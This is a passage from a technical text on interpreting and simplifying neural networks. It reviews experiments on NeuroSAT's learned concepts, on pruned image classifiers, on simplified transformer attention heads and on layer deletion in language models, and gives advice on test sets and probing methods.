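To find out whether NeuroSAT keeps track of this, Shoham and colleagues ran it for 500 rounds on formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables, far more than the 10 to 40 it had seen in training. The formulas were sparse (c between 0.5 and 1.6), dense (3.75 to 4.25) or planted. For each set, they averaged the covariance matrices over all rounds and formulas and computed the principal components. The first component accounted for about 90 percent of the variance and the second for about 8 percent. Most results barely changed when they kept only the 16 largest of each component's 128 entries.

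The sign of a literal's first component gives its truth value. A literal and its negation should have opposite values, and on dense formulas only 3.2 percent of variables violated this. The further this component is from zero, the higher the literal's support. For clauses, a positive first component indicates that a single variable supports the clause. This was true of 89 percent of the supported clauses in dense formulas.

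Appearance count, the number of clauses a variable occurs in, depends on both components. When Shoham and colleagues plotted the literals in two dimensions, those with the same count lay along the same curve. They also found that after one round, NeuroSAT's assignment matched the majority vote, which makes a variable true if it occurs unnegated at least as often as negated.

The majority vote is weak evidence of learning, though. If all literals start from the same vector and all clauses have three literals, every clause receives the same total message in the first round, so literals can then differ only in how many clauses they belong to. Almost any network of this design would begin with the majority vote, as long as its first component increased with the number of incoming messages.

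The evidence for the concept of support is better. When NeuroSAT solved a dense formula, 92 percent of variables with a support of three had a first component in the expected range. When it ended far from any solution, only 61 percent did. Shoham and colleagues interpret this difference as evidence that the concept is necessary. But the failure could instead explain the lower percentage, since a run that is going badly for some other reason might produce vectors that don't match the assignment.

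They also changed the input to see how the vectors would change. In a planted formula with 1,000 variables and 15,000 clauses, they chose three variables that have the same value in every solution and added one clause that those values violate. The three variables' vectors moved into the region that normally indicates no support. Yet in the planted assignment, each variable would support about six clauses on average, so the first component can't be just a count of support. It may be closer to a measure of how settled a variable's value is, which usually correlates with support.

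Support is useful to a solver. WalkSAT, a classical algorithm, repeatedly picks a clause that doesn't hold and flips one of its variables. Shoham and colleagues made it prefer variables with a support of zero or one, in proportions suggested by NeuroSAT's behavior, and it converged about 1.5 times faster. This meets their requirement that a concept be useful and teachable, but it doesn't show that NeuroSAT relies on support itself.

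### Rival accounts of the mechanism

Shoham and colleagues also rewrote NeuroSAT as a short algorithm. It starts from the majority vote, computes the support of every variable during the first 30 rounds, and then flips variables one at a time, mostly those with low support. In *G4SATBench*, Li, Guo and Si (2023) similarly find that GNN solvers in general learn something like greedy local search but struggle to learn backtracking, where a solver undoes earlier choices.

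The rewritten algorithm leaves out much of what NeuroSAT does. In the first 30 rounds, NeuroSAT flips tens of variables per round and gets much closer to a solution. Shoham and colleagues make no claim about what guides it in those rounds. Their algorithm then picks variables to flip at random, with probabilities based on how often NeuroSAT flipped variables with the same level of support. NeuroSAT's update has no random step, so the algorithm describes how often the network flips variables but not how it selects them.

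Hůla and colleagues compare NeuroSAT to a different kind of solver, based on semidefinite relaxation. Suppose each variable is +1 or −1, and let y₀ stand for "true", so that variable i is true when yᵢ = y₀. For clauses with two literals, the value of "xᵢ or not xⱼ" is then

¾ + ¼y₀yᵢ − ¼y₀yⱼ + ¼yᵢyⱼ

This equals 0 when xᵢ is false and xⱼ is true, and 1 otherwise. Adding up these values over all the clauses gives the number of clauses that hold. The relaxation replaces each y with a vector of length 1 and each product with an inner product, so a solver can improve the total gradually instead of flipping variables. At the end, the solver sets a variable to true if its vector points towards y₀.

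To test the comparison, Hůla and colleagues calculated this total from the network's literal vectors after every round, on several hundred formulas with two-literal clauses. The total rose from round to round and leveled off somewhat below the value a semidefinite solver reached. Part of the gap probably came from y₀, the vector for "true", which NeuroSAT doesn't have and the researchers had to estimate from the literals that ended up true.

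A rising total doesn't distinguish the two accounts very well. Any process, including local search, that gradually separates the literals into two groups while satisfying more clauses should raise the total. The relaxed problem is also convex, so a solver should reach the same best total from any starting point, but NeuroSAT's success depends on where it starts. With one set of random starting vectors, the version built by Hůla and colleagues solved 80 percent of the satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, and with 32 sets it solved 89 percent. In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) accept that whatever such networks optimize must be non-convex, because the networks can get stuck.

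The accounts may be compatible, since the vectors could change gradually, as in a continuous optimization, while only one or two truth values flip in each round. But nobody knows how NeuroSAT determines its next change, so the experiments can't check whether a simplified network does it in the same way. They can compare only accuracy and concepts.

### Replacing the LSTM with a plain cell

In the first simplification, Shoham and colleagues replaced both LSTMs with a single tanh layer:

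C ← tanh(FC(Mᵀ L_msg(L)) + FC(C))

L ← tanh(FC(flip(L), M C_msg(C)) + FC(L))

FC stands for a learned affine map, with separate weights each time it appears. Shoham and colleagues kept the MLPs that produce the messages and trained the RNN version from scratch on the same formulas with the same one-bit loss.

They call the resulting accuracy "identical" to NeuroSAT's, and use the same word for the accuracy of the second, "detangled" simplification. Their appendix gives the following solve rates for satisfiable random formulas.

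| Clause density | Original | RNN | Detangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| 4.0 | 67% | 70% | 45% |
| 4.1 | 48% | 32% | 32% |
| 4.2 | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| 4.25 | 43% | 26% | 16% |

All three networks solved the sparse formulas, and they solved at least 96 percent of the planted ones at every density. They differed only on hard formulas. The original solved an average of 54 percent over the last four rows, the RNN 48 percent and the detangled network 29 percent.

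The RNN's results are hard to interpret. It did slightly better than the original at densities of 4.0 and 4.2, but 16 or 17 points worse at 4.1 and 4.25. The original's results are also odd, because its success rate was ten points higher at 4.2 than at 4.1, although the higher density should be harder. That increase is unlikely to be chance if each density had 400 formulas, as the description of the datasets implies. Something other than density probably differed between the sets.

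Shoham and colleagues report one solve rate for each architecture and don't mention training any of them more than once. The ranges they give for the concepts describe variation between formulas and rounds, not between training runs. An RNN trained from different starting weights might have matched the original at 4.25, or done even worse. They also compared their RNN with an existing NeuroSAT, so there is no new run of the original architecture to indicate how much the results vary by chance. The results show that these particular networks aren't "identical", but not how much the LSTM improves accuracy.

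The detangled network's results are clearer, because it was 16 to 35 points behind the original at all five densities.

A lower solve rate could mean that a network is slower, not that it is unable to find the solution. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, found that NeuroSAT solved many more formulas when it ran for longer, and they recommend running it for twice as many rounds as there are variables. That would be 4,000 rounds for the largest formulas here, but the networks ran for only 500.

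The solve rates also combine formulas of very different sizes. Skenderi and colleagues estimate that as formulas grow, an unsupervised version of NeuroSAT stops finding solutions above a density of about 3.8, compared with 4.2 for the best classical local search. The original network might therefore solve most formulas with 500 variables but few with 2,000. If so, the simplified networks might just reach their limit at a smaller size.

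### A network that had to copy

The second simplification, which Shoham and colleagues call DetangledNeuroSAT, removes much more:

C ← tanh(FC(MᵀL))

L ← tanh(FC(MC) + FC(L − flip(L)))

The simpler network keeps no history for the clauses, so their new vectors depend only on the literals' current vectors. It also has no message MLPs. Each literal receives the difference between its own vector and its negation's, instead of both vectors. The network has 91 percent fewer weights than NeuroSAT.

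Taking the difference between a literal and its negation discards information. In NeuroSAT, the two have opposite values on the first principal component and similar values on the second, so subtracting one from the other doubles the first component and nearly cancels the second. If the detangled network has the same layout, it can carry each literal's truth value directly from one round to the next, but it has to recompute most of the second component from the clauses' messages.

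Shoham and colleagues couldn't train this network to predict satisfiability, so they switched to teacher-student training, with NeuroSAT as the teacher. Linear layers compressed the 128 numbers in each vector to 64, separately for literals and clauses, and the loss was the mean squared difference between the teacher's and the student's compressed vectors. Each training step adjusted the clauses with the literals fixed, then the literals with the clauses fixed, and repeated this for 50 rounds of message passing. Matching all 128 numbers directly didn't work, and neither did any further simplification of the network.

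The two simplified networks therefore provide different evidence about the concepts. The RNN's training didn't use NeuroSAT's internal states. The concepts it shares with NeuroSAT can't depend on the LSTM's gates, and probably come from the task together with the graph structure that both networks use. The evidence would be stronger if Shoham and colleagues had taken the same measurements in an untrained network, because some concepts, such as the majority vote, may need little training.

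The detangled network was trained directly to reproduce the states that contain the concepts. Two directions account for about 98 percent of the variance in those states, so a good 64-number summary would almost certainly include both. Finding the concepts in the detangled network therefore shows only that the simpler architecture can represent them.

Mojžíšek and colleagues provide some independent evidence for the simplest concept, assignment. They trained networks with both kinds of cell and several losses, and found that the vectors separated into two groups corresponding to true and false, even when the training used only the one bit per formula. They didn't test for support.

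### The same concept scores with different solve rates

The concept measures don't rise and fall with the solve rates. These measures, shown in the table, are the share of supported clauses with a positive first component and the share of variables that lie closest to the curve for their appearance count.

| Measure | Original | RNN | Detangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause support, dense formulas | 89% | 89% | 89% |
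| Appearance count, dense, variables that appear once | 83% | 57% | 65% |
| Appearance count, dense, six times or more | 76% | 87% | 83% |
| Appearance count, sparse, variables that appear once | 91% | 60% | 82% |
| Appearance count, sparse, six times or more | 85% | 78% | 80% |

All three networks have the same score for clause support, although the detangled one solves far fewer dense formulas. Tracking support may not be enough to solve hard formulas. A network also has to choose which of many weakly supported variables to flip, and the detangled network may be worse at that. Or the networks may differ in how well they track support, and the measure may be too coarse to detect the difference.

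This measure is coarse because it considers only the sign of one component, and only in clauses that have support. A network that gave every clause a positive value would score 100 percent without distinguishing supported clauses from the rest. The plots for the original show the two kinds of clause separating, but the 89 percent figure alone doesn't establish this for the others.

The measure for literals has a similar problem. Shoham and colleagues chose a range of values for each level of support, separately for each network, and counted how many variables fell inside the range for their level. For the RNN on sparse formulas, the ranges overlap so much that a value of 0.30 is in all four, from no support to a support of three. Between 76 and 88 percent of variables are in the right range, but many of them could also be in other ranges.

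The RNN's ranges also differ more between sparse and dense formulas than the original's. In the original, a support of one corresponds to values of roughly 2 to 3 on both, but in the RNN it corresponds to about 0.3 on sparse formulas and 4.3 to 6.3 on dense ones. So the two networks may represent the concept differently even where their scores are similar.

The figures for appearance count are weak evidence that the simplified networks became less accurate because they lost a concept, since very few variables in dense formulas appear only once. At a density of 4, a variable occurs in 12 clauses on average. Fewer than one in 10,000 occurs in only one, and about 98 percent occur in six or more, where both simplified networks score higher than the original. Even if the counts referred to literals, which occur half as often, only about 1.5 percent would appear once.

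The RNN's score falls from 91 to 60 percent on variables that appear once, which are common in sparse formulas. It still solves all the sparse formulas, so a precise appearance count can't be essential for solving them. The RNN keeps both components but does worse than the detangled network on variables that appear once, so losing the second component doesn't explain the weaker scores.

There may also be a selection effect. The original's figures for literal support and appearance count come only from runs that found a solution. If the same is true of the simplified networks, the detangled network's figures at a density of 4.25 come from about one formula in six, and probably from the easier ones. Comparing all three networks on the same formulas, including those only the original solved, would be more informative.

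### What a network can represent and what it can learn

The detangled network failed with the one-bit loss at least partly because training didn't find weights that work. Its architecture allows such weights, since after copying NeuroSAT it solved nearly all the planted formulas and three quarters of the random ones at a density of 3.8.

The one-bit loss gives the student only one bit of information per formula, after the last round. In the tests that Mojžíšek and colleagues used, a formula with 40 variables has about 228 clauses, so its graph has about 308 nodes. Matching 64 numbers per node would give the student nearly 20,000 targets in each round.

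Other simplified versions of NeuroSAT help narrow down what makes the one-bit loss work. Hůla and colleagues kept the LSTMs but removed the message MLPs and reduced the vectors from 128 numbers to 16. Mojžíšek and colleagues trained plain cells on both the literal graph, which NeuroSAT uses, and the variable graph, which has one node per variable and uses separate message MLPs for negated and ordinary occurrences.

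| Network | Cell | Message MLPs | Clause history | Learned from the one-bit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | LSTM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hůla and colleagues | LSTM | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shoham and colleagues, RNN | Plain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mojžíšek and colleagues, variable graph | Plain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mojžíšek and colleagues, literal graph | Plain | No | Yes | No |
| Shoham and colleagues, detangled | Plain | No | No | No |

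The networks that learned had an LSTM, message MLPs or both, while the two that failed had neither. One of the failed networks still had its clause history, so losing that history may not be what made the detangled network untrainable. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on only six networks, which also differ in size and training procedure. Adding the message MLPs back to the detangled network would be an easy way to test it.

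The failures may also depend on the training settings. Mojžíšek and colleagues report that plain cells were very sensitive to these settings, and that the plain cell on the literal graph stayed close to random guessing in their final setup.

The same network did learn with other losses. It solved 48.6 percent of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables when trained to predict known solutions, and 51.4 percent when trained with a loss that penalizes unsatisfied clauses. The architecture could therefore represent a reasonable solver, even though training with the one-bit loss hadn't produced one.

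These experiments also show that the value of an LSTM depends on the rest of the design.

| Graph | Training | Plain cell | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Known solutions | 48.6% | 56.8% |
| Literal | Penalty on clauses | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Variable | Known solutions | 68.8% | 66.4% |
| Variable | Penalty on clauses | 51.6% | 56.4% |

The LSTM was about 8 to 11 points better on the literal graph, but slightly worse on the variable graph when the networks learned from known solutions. Any claim about whether satisfiability needs an LSTM therefore has to specify the graph and the loss.

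Hůla and colleagues stopped training both the simplified network and the original when they reached 85 percent accuracy, so their equal accuracy doesn't show that they are equally good. Training time is more informative. The simplified network took 34 minutes when it began with small formulas and moved on to larger ones, and 3 hours and 44 minutes without this curriculum. The original NeuroSAT took 5 hours and 23 minutes. A better order of examples can make a large difference to how easily a network learns, so a failed attempt with one training procedure is weak evidence that an architecture is unsuitable.

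Earlier research on shallow networks also found a difference between what a network can compute and what it learns through ordinary training. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2014) trained networks to recognize speech sounds. A network with one nonlinear hidden layer and about 12 million weights had an error rate of 23.1 percent when it learned from the labels, compared with 21.9 percent for a network of the same size with three hidden layers. When the shallow network learned to reproduce the outputs of a group of more accurate convolutional networks, its error fell to 21.6 percent, slightly below the deeper network's.

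This doesn't work for every task. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban and colleagues (2017) trained shallow students on the small images of CIFAR-10 and found that the students needed several convolutional layers to come close to their teacher, even with a similar number of weights. A failure under teacher-student training is better evidence of a limit on what the architecture can represent at that size than a failure under ordinary training, though another training method might still succeed.

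The detangled network is an intermediate case, since it learned from its teacher but still did much worse on hard formulas. The architecture may be too simple to do better, or the copy may be imperfect. The student learned to match NeuroSAT for 50 rounds, and if the tests again ran for 500, small errors had much longer to build up. One could test this by training the copied weights further with the original one-bit loss. If the solve rate at a density of 4.25 rose from 16 percent towards 43, the architecture wasn't the limit. Shoham and colleagues don't report trying this.

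## Testing accuracy where the simplified network is likely to fail

An unchanged average score is weak evidence when the test is too easy to show differences between the networks, as sparse formulas were for the three versions of NeuroSAT. The same is true when the inputs the simplified network fails on are rare, or when the test data resemble the data used to fit the replacement. Balogh's tests on Wikipedia text, for example, could not show how much worse the linear maps did on fiction.

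Suppose a network classifies 90 percent of 10,000 test examples correctly, including 90 of the 100 examples in some rare group. If the simplified network gets all 100 of those wrong and matches the original everywhere else, its accuracy is 89.1 percent. If it also gained 90 correct answers among the other 9,900 examples, the two networks' accuracies would be equal. With only 1,000 test examples, a drop of 0.9 points is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

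Rare failures barely change accuracy, because each example counts as at most one error, however badly the network does on it. The cross-entropy loss on a single token has no upper limit, which is why 0.1 percent of tokens could dominate the mean loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm. But the mean loss reveals a rare failure only if the test text includes inputs that trigger it.

### The images that pruned classifiers lose

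In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues looked for concentrated losses of this kind in image classifiers. They trained 30 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then trained 30 more at each of four levels of pruning, gradually setting the smallest weights to zero during training.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a changed prediction |
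|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

For each class, they checked whether accuracy had changed by more or less than the network's overall accuracy. At 50 percent pruning, overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but the change in 170 classes differed significantly from that. The classes that got worse lost much more, on average, than the others gained. The last column shows the number of images for which the most common prediction among the 30 pruned networks differed from that among the 30 unpruned networks.

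Some of these changes would have happened without any pruning. The test used a 5 percent threshold, so about 50 of 1,000 classes should pass it by chance, and 68 is not far above that. Hooker and colleagues also tested networks whose weights they had only rounded to 16 bits. Rounding left accuracy at 76.65 percent, but there were still 58 changed classes and 2,019 changed images. About 2,000 changed images may therefore be normal between any two groups of training runs. The effects of heavier pruning are much clearer.

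The images whose predictions changed after pruning were also hard for the unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8 percent of them correctly. People who examined a sample judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20 percent of these images, compared with 9 percent of others. Many showed several objects, so a changed prediction could be a switch between two reasonable labels. However, the pruned networks were also more sensitive to blur, noise and other corruptions, which is harder to explain by bad labels.

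### Simplified representations on unfamiliar inputs

Later research found similar problems in transformers, where the losses can affect whole categories of input. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied simplifications that researchers use to interpret a network. They trained small transformers on balanced brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. Each closing bracket must match the type of the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

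The transformers had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth at every position, and the second used the depth to find the matching opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head in three ways, without retraining the network:

- Dimensionality reduction keeps only the main directions of the queries and keys. Singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, finds these directions in vectors from 1,000 training sentences.
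- Clustering sorts the same vectors into groups, then replaces every query and key with the center of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention leaves the queries and keys alone but gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position. It doesn't depend on any data.

They tested the original and simplified networks on closing brackets at least 10 positions away from the opening brackets they match. A sentence's structure is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, ignoring their types.

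| Test sentences | What is new | Original network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures, up to 30 tokens | Bracket types only | 100% |
| Unseen structures, in a short and a long set | The structure | Nearly 100% |
| Unseen depth | Nesting deeper than in training | About 75% |

Each simplified network was compared with the original on how often the two predicted the same bracket and on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention patterns. The divergence is zero when the patterns are identical and grows the more they differ.

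On seen structures, the researchers could reduce the queries and keys from 32 dimensions to four and get the same prediction as the original network almost every time. On unseen structures, the simplified network often disagreed with the original, which was nearly always right. Even with eight dimensions, it got some brackets wrong at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. Simplifying the network by clustering also led to more disagreement with the original on unseen structures than on seen ones.

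When the simplified head made errors, it tended to attend to a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number. One of the largest directions encodes whether the depth is odd or even, so the errors suggest that the simplification kept this distinction but lost some of the finer information about depth. A short, familiar sentence has few brackets to choose between, so the coarse information is probably enough.

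Nearly every new sentence has a structure that didn't occur among the 200,000 training sentences, because a sentence of 30 brackets can have more than 9 million structures. When Friedman and colleagues drew a fresh sample from the training distribution, the results were almost identical to those on long sentences with unseen structures. The simplified networks therefore failed on ordinary held-out data too, and looked faithful only on an unusually easy set. Only the depth test clearly goes beyond the training data.

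One-hot attention matched the original well on every set except unseen depth, where it had the opposite problem of being slightly more accurate than the original. In many of the cases that only one-hot attention got right, the original head gave the correct bracket the most attention but also gave some to others. Suppose it gives 40 percent to the correct bracket, a "(", and 30 percent to each of two "[" brackets. The wrong brackets get 60 percent in total, so the network may predict "]". With one-hot attention, all the attention goes to the "(", so the network predicts ")".

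This is an improvement for an engineer, but an explanation of the original network has to predict its mistakes as well as its successes. A researcher who trusted the one-hot version would expect the original to handle deep nesting better than it does, and would miss that it fails because its attention is spread too widely. If the purpose is to anticipate failures, an overly optimistic explanation can be more dangerous than an overly pessimistic one.

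Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. When they simplified one attention head at a time, agreement with the original was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. Agreement was not clearly lower on Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because other features of the code also help predict the brackets.

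The gap was larger for predictions that depend on finding a specific earlier item, such as closing a bracket or repeating a variable name, and smaller for whitespace and common keywords, which are easier to guess from nearby characters. For repeated words, reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement to 75 percent on Java and 61 percent on the other languages. This head seems to be part of a copying mechanism that looks for earlier occurrences of the current text.

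These agreement figures include only characters that the original network predicted correctly, so they leave out cases where a simplified network corrects the original's mistakes. In a separate comparison on closing brackets, agreement was lower where the original was wrong.

The problem doesn't appear in every test. On a task of translating instructions into commands, there was no clear gap for a verb that the network had seen only by itself in training, and a small gap for longer sequences. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might reduce the gaps, but it can still drop a feature that matters a lot on unusual inputs, because it keeps only the directions that account for the most variation.

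### Deleting layers from language models

Deleting a transformer layer replaces its attention and MLP updates with zero, so the residual stream passes through unchanged. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted blocks of consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. They chose the block whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions, then fine-tuned the model briefly. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, stayed fairly flat until they had removed 45 to 55 percent of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35 percent in Mistral-7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in Qwen models. When they removed more, scores fell abruptly to the level of guessing.

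The cross-entropy loss, in contrast, rose slowly and steadily as they removed layers, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. A multiple-choice score can stay the same despite this damage because the model only has to rank the right option first. Suppose the probability of the right option falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the other three options get about 0.23 each. The model still answers correctly, but the loss rises from 0.36 to 1.20.

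Other scores for Llama-2-70B fell as soon as layers were removed, including scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. HellaSwag is also multiple choice, so that format alone doesn't keep a score from falling.

Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations. The deeper layers might be needed for complicated computation, or for writing many tokens before an answer. To tell these apart, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU. The score again stayed flat over a range of layer deletions, which they took as initial evidence for the first explanation. But writing out the reasoning lowered the intact model's score from about 69 to 43 percent, so the result may not apply to tasks where written reasoning helps.

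In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed up to three of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B and up to two of the 28 layers of s1.1-7B, both models that rely on long written reasoning. They used three methods, one of which merges neighboring layers. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score declined only gradually as layers were removed. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition math problems, Qwen3-8B with one layer removed got 35 percent right when allowed 512 reasoning tokens and 45 percent when allowed 8,192. With two layers removed, it got 8 and 15 percent. These are averages over the three methods, before any fine-tuning.

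The damaged models often got stuck in loops. Wang and colleagues counted an output as looping if it repeated some 30-token sequence at least ten times. Before the deletion, 30 percent of s1.1-7B's outputs looped. After one layer was deleted, 77 to 97 percent did, depending on the method. Fine-tuning the whole model on worked solutions eliminated the loops. On average, the fine-tuned versions also checked their work and backtracked about as often as the original, as judged by another language model.

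Accuracy recovered much less. With Qwen3-8B, the accuracy gap to the original model widened as the reasoning budget increased. In one example from s1.1-7B, fine-tuning replaced an endless loop with a readable solution, but the solution used the prime 11 where the problem required 17 and gave the answer 5 instead of 110. Someone who checked a few outputs only for repetition would have thought the repair had worked.

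Some of the damage may come from removing the wrong layers. One of the methods removes the layers that change the direction of the residual stream least, but which layers those are depends on the text used to measure the change. With books, as in the main experiments, the first three layers to remove from Qwen3-8B were 20, 17 and 21, but with math problems they were 2, 3 and 1. Choosing layers better might reduce the damage, but Wang and colleagues also removed each layer in turn and found that nearly all of them contributed to long reasoning.

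In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the layers from four models, then fine-tuned the shortened models on answers generated by the originals. The table shows the final scores as a percentage of the original's.

| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | Code from descriptions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
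| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 75.8% | 39.0% | 75.4% |
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9% | 25.9% | 29.8% | 87.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 39.5% | 71.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 32.9% | 39.8% | 86.1% |

These percentages overstate how much performance survives on the multiple-choice tests, because a model that only guesses still keeps a good part of its score. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, Llama's figure falls from 90 percent to about 84. Results also vary across the generation tasks. Mistral kept most of its coding score but almost none of its summarization score, although Shrestha and colleagues describe summarization as relatively robust.

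Shrestha and colleagues also fine-tuned the shortened models on the original models' solutions to GSM8K training problems, which they describe as a more favorable test of recovery. Llama's accuracy had fallen from 79.3 to 0.9 percent after the deletion, and it recovered to at most 51.5 percent. Qwen's fell from 89.4 to 2.1 percent and recovered to 65.2, while Mistral reached only 11.3 percent, compared with 46.1 for the original. However, Llama had reached 60.1 percent, and Mistral about 18, after fine-tuning on general instructions, so a better fine-tuning method might restore more. Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

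Part of the loss is in basic arithmetic. One shortened model incorrectly wrote that 32 × 6 = 364 and 364 × 7 = 2448. To separate arithmetic from long writing, the researchers asked questions such as "(7 + 5) − 6", where the answer is a single digit. Average accuracy across three models still fell to 29 percent, so long outputs can't be the only cause of the damage, though they may make it worse. Fine-tuning repaired only some of it. Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half the layers, showed the same weakness after training on about 94 billion additional tokens.

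A network's other properties don't always change along with its accuracy. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) describes removing attention layers from Llama-2 and measuring how faithful explanations of its answers were. One measure, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's confidence after deleting the words that an explanation marks as important. On a sentiment test, it rose from 0.108 to 0.233 with four layers removed, then fell to −0.012 with twelve removed. These changes didn't consistently match the drops in accuracy, so a method for explaining the original model's answers should be tested again on the simplified one.

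### Assembling a test set

A test set should have several levels of difficulty, each scored separately. The most informative levels are those where the original network succeeds perhaps 30 to 80 percent of the time, because both networks succeed on much easier examples and fail on much harder ones. For NeuroSAT, clause density provides a scale of difficulty. For a language model, the scale could be the number of steps in a calculation or the distance between a fact and the question about it.

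The set also needs an ordinary held-out sample and several out-of-distribution tests. These tests are more useful when they change only one property at a time, such as length, nesting depth or programming language. Any data used to choose the component, fit the replacement or select a fine-tuned version should stay out of the final test.

Researchers need enough test examples from each rare group. If a network makes no errors on 30 examples from a group, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, and it takes about 300 examples without an error to bring that limit down to 1 percent. When there are hundreds of groups, some will look worse by chance, so researchers should check a suspicious group on a second sample. They should also report the median, 99th percentile, 99.9th percentile and maximum loss along with the mean, and inspect the examples with the highest losses.

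Researchers should check calibration separately on each part of the test set. They can group predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Removing LayerNorm made GPT-2 overconfident even though its loss hardly changed, and a replacement could make a network overconfident only on unfamiliar inputs.

Tests of language models should also have them write complete answers, with the same token limit they would have in normal use. Researchers can score these answers at several token limits and count loops and unfinished outputs separately from wrong answers. If the simplified model falls further behind the original as the limit rises, a test with short answers will underestimate the damage.

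The most direct test compares the simplified network with the original on each example. If both get 90 percent of 10,000 examples right, they may be right on the same 9,000, or there may be as many as 2,000 that only one of them gets right. It is useful to count the examples that only the original gets right separately from those that only the simplified network gets right. When both are wrong, they may still give different answers. For language models, this comparison works best token by token on a fixed text, because the texts the two models generate diverge after the first token that differs.

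Two training runs of the same architecture normally disagree on some examples. When the simplified network is fine-tuned or retrained, researchers therefore need to train both it and its matched control with several seeds. If two controls disagree on 4 percent of examples, and a control and a simplified network disagree on 5 percent, the replacement probably accounts for little of the disagreement. When the replacement is swapped in without further training of the network, researchers can refit the replacement on different samples and check whether the same examples fail each time.

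## Testing whether the mechanism survived

Two networks can agree on every example in a good test set and still reach their answers differently, as the counting and pattern networks for XOR do. To compare mechanisms, researchers have to examine the internal states. They can read a concept out of a state, change the concept and watch the output, exchange states between inputs, or run their own explanation in place of a component. Each of these tests is harder for a wrong explanation to pass than the one before it, but a wrong explanation can pass even the last.

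### Reading a concept out

The weakest of these tests compares how accurately probes can read the concept from the original and simplified networks. A fair comparison uses the same kind of probe and the same amount of training data for both, and measures accuracy on inputs new to the probes. After a direct swap, a stricter test is to apply the original network's probe unchanged. If it still works, the network probably still encodes the concept the same way. If only a newly trained probe works, the information is there but its encoding has changed.

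A high score can come from the probe rather than the network. A flexible probe may memorize which states go with which labels, or compute the concept from a state that only identifies the input. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure this memorization. A control task keeps the inputs and the set of possible labels but assigns the labels at random. In a test of grammar, for example, each word gets a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them.

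Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. Suppose a flexible probe scores 96 percent on the real labels and 90 percent on the random ones, while a linear probe scores 91 and 60 percent. The linear probe is less accurate on the real labels, but its selectivity is 31 points compared with 6, so its result is better evidence about the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers never settled how to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy. They list control tasks as one of several proposals.

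Another control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely produces a different hidden state for every input. Its states therefore contain, in principle, all the information in the input, and a powerful enough probe could compute any concept from them. Training can make a concept easy to read with a simple probe, so the evidence that a network learned the concept is how much better the probe does on the trained network than on the untrained one. The NeuroSAT experiments didn't measure this difference for the concept of support.

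Neither control detects a concept that the network has learned to represent but doesn't use, such as "both are true" in the pattern network with an extra unit. The researcher has to intervene to detect such a concept.

### Changing the concept

Suppose a linear probe reads the concept's value as r = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state and w and b are the probe's weights and bias. To change the reading to t, the researcher replaces h with

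h′ = h + (t − r)w/‖w‖²

This is the smallest change that gives the new reading. The researcher then runs the rest of the network and checks whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the concept. In the pattern network, changing the extra unit would alter the probe's reading but not the output, so the concept would fail the test.

In NeuroSAT, researchers could lower one variable's support reading without changing the formula, then check whether the network became more likely to flip that variable. Shoham and colleagues changed the formula instead, which can affect the network in many other ways.

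A change in the output shows that something along the direction w affects behavior, but it might be a different quantity that usually varies with the concept. For example, if variables with low support also tend to occur in few clauses, w may carry both support and the number of clauses. A large edit can also push the state outside its normal range and disrupt the network generally. Researchers can check for this disruption by making edits of the same length in random directions and by measuring outputs that the concept shouldn't affect.

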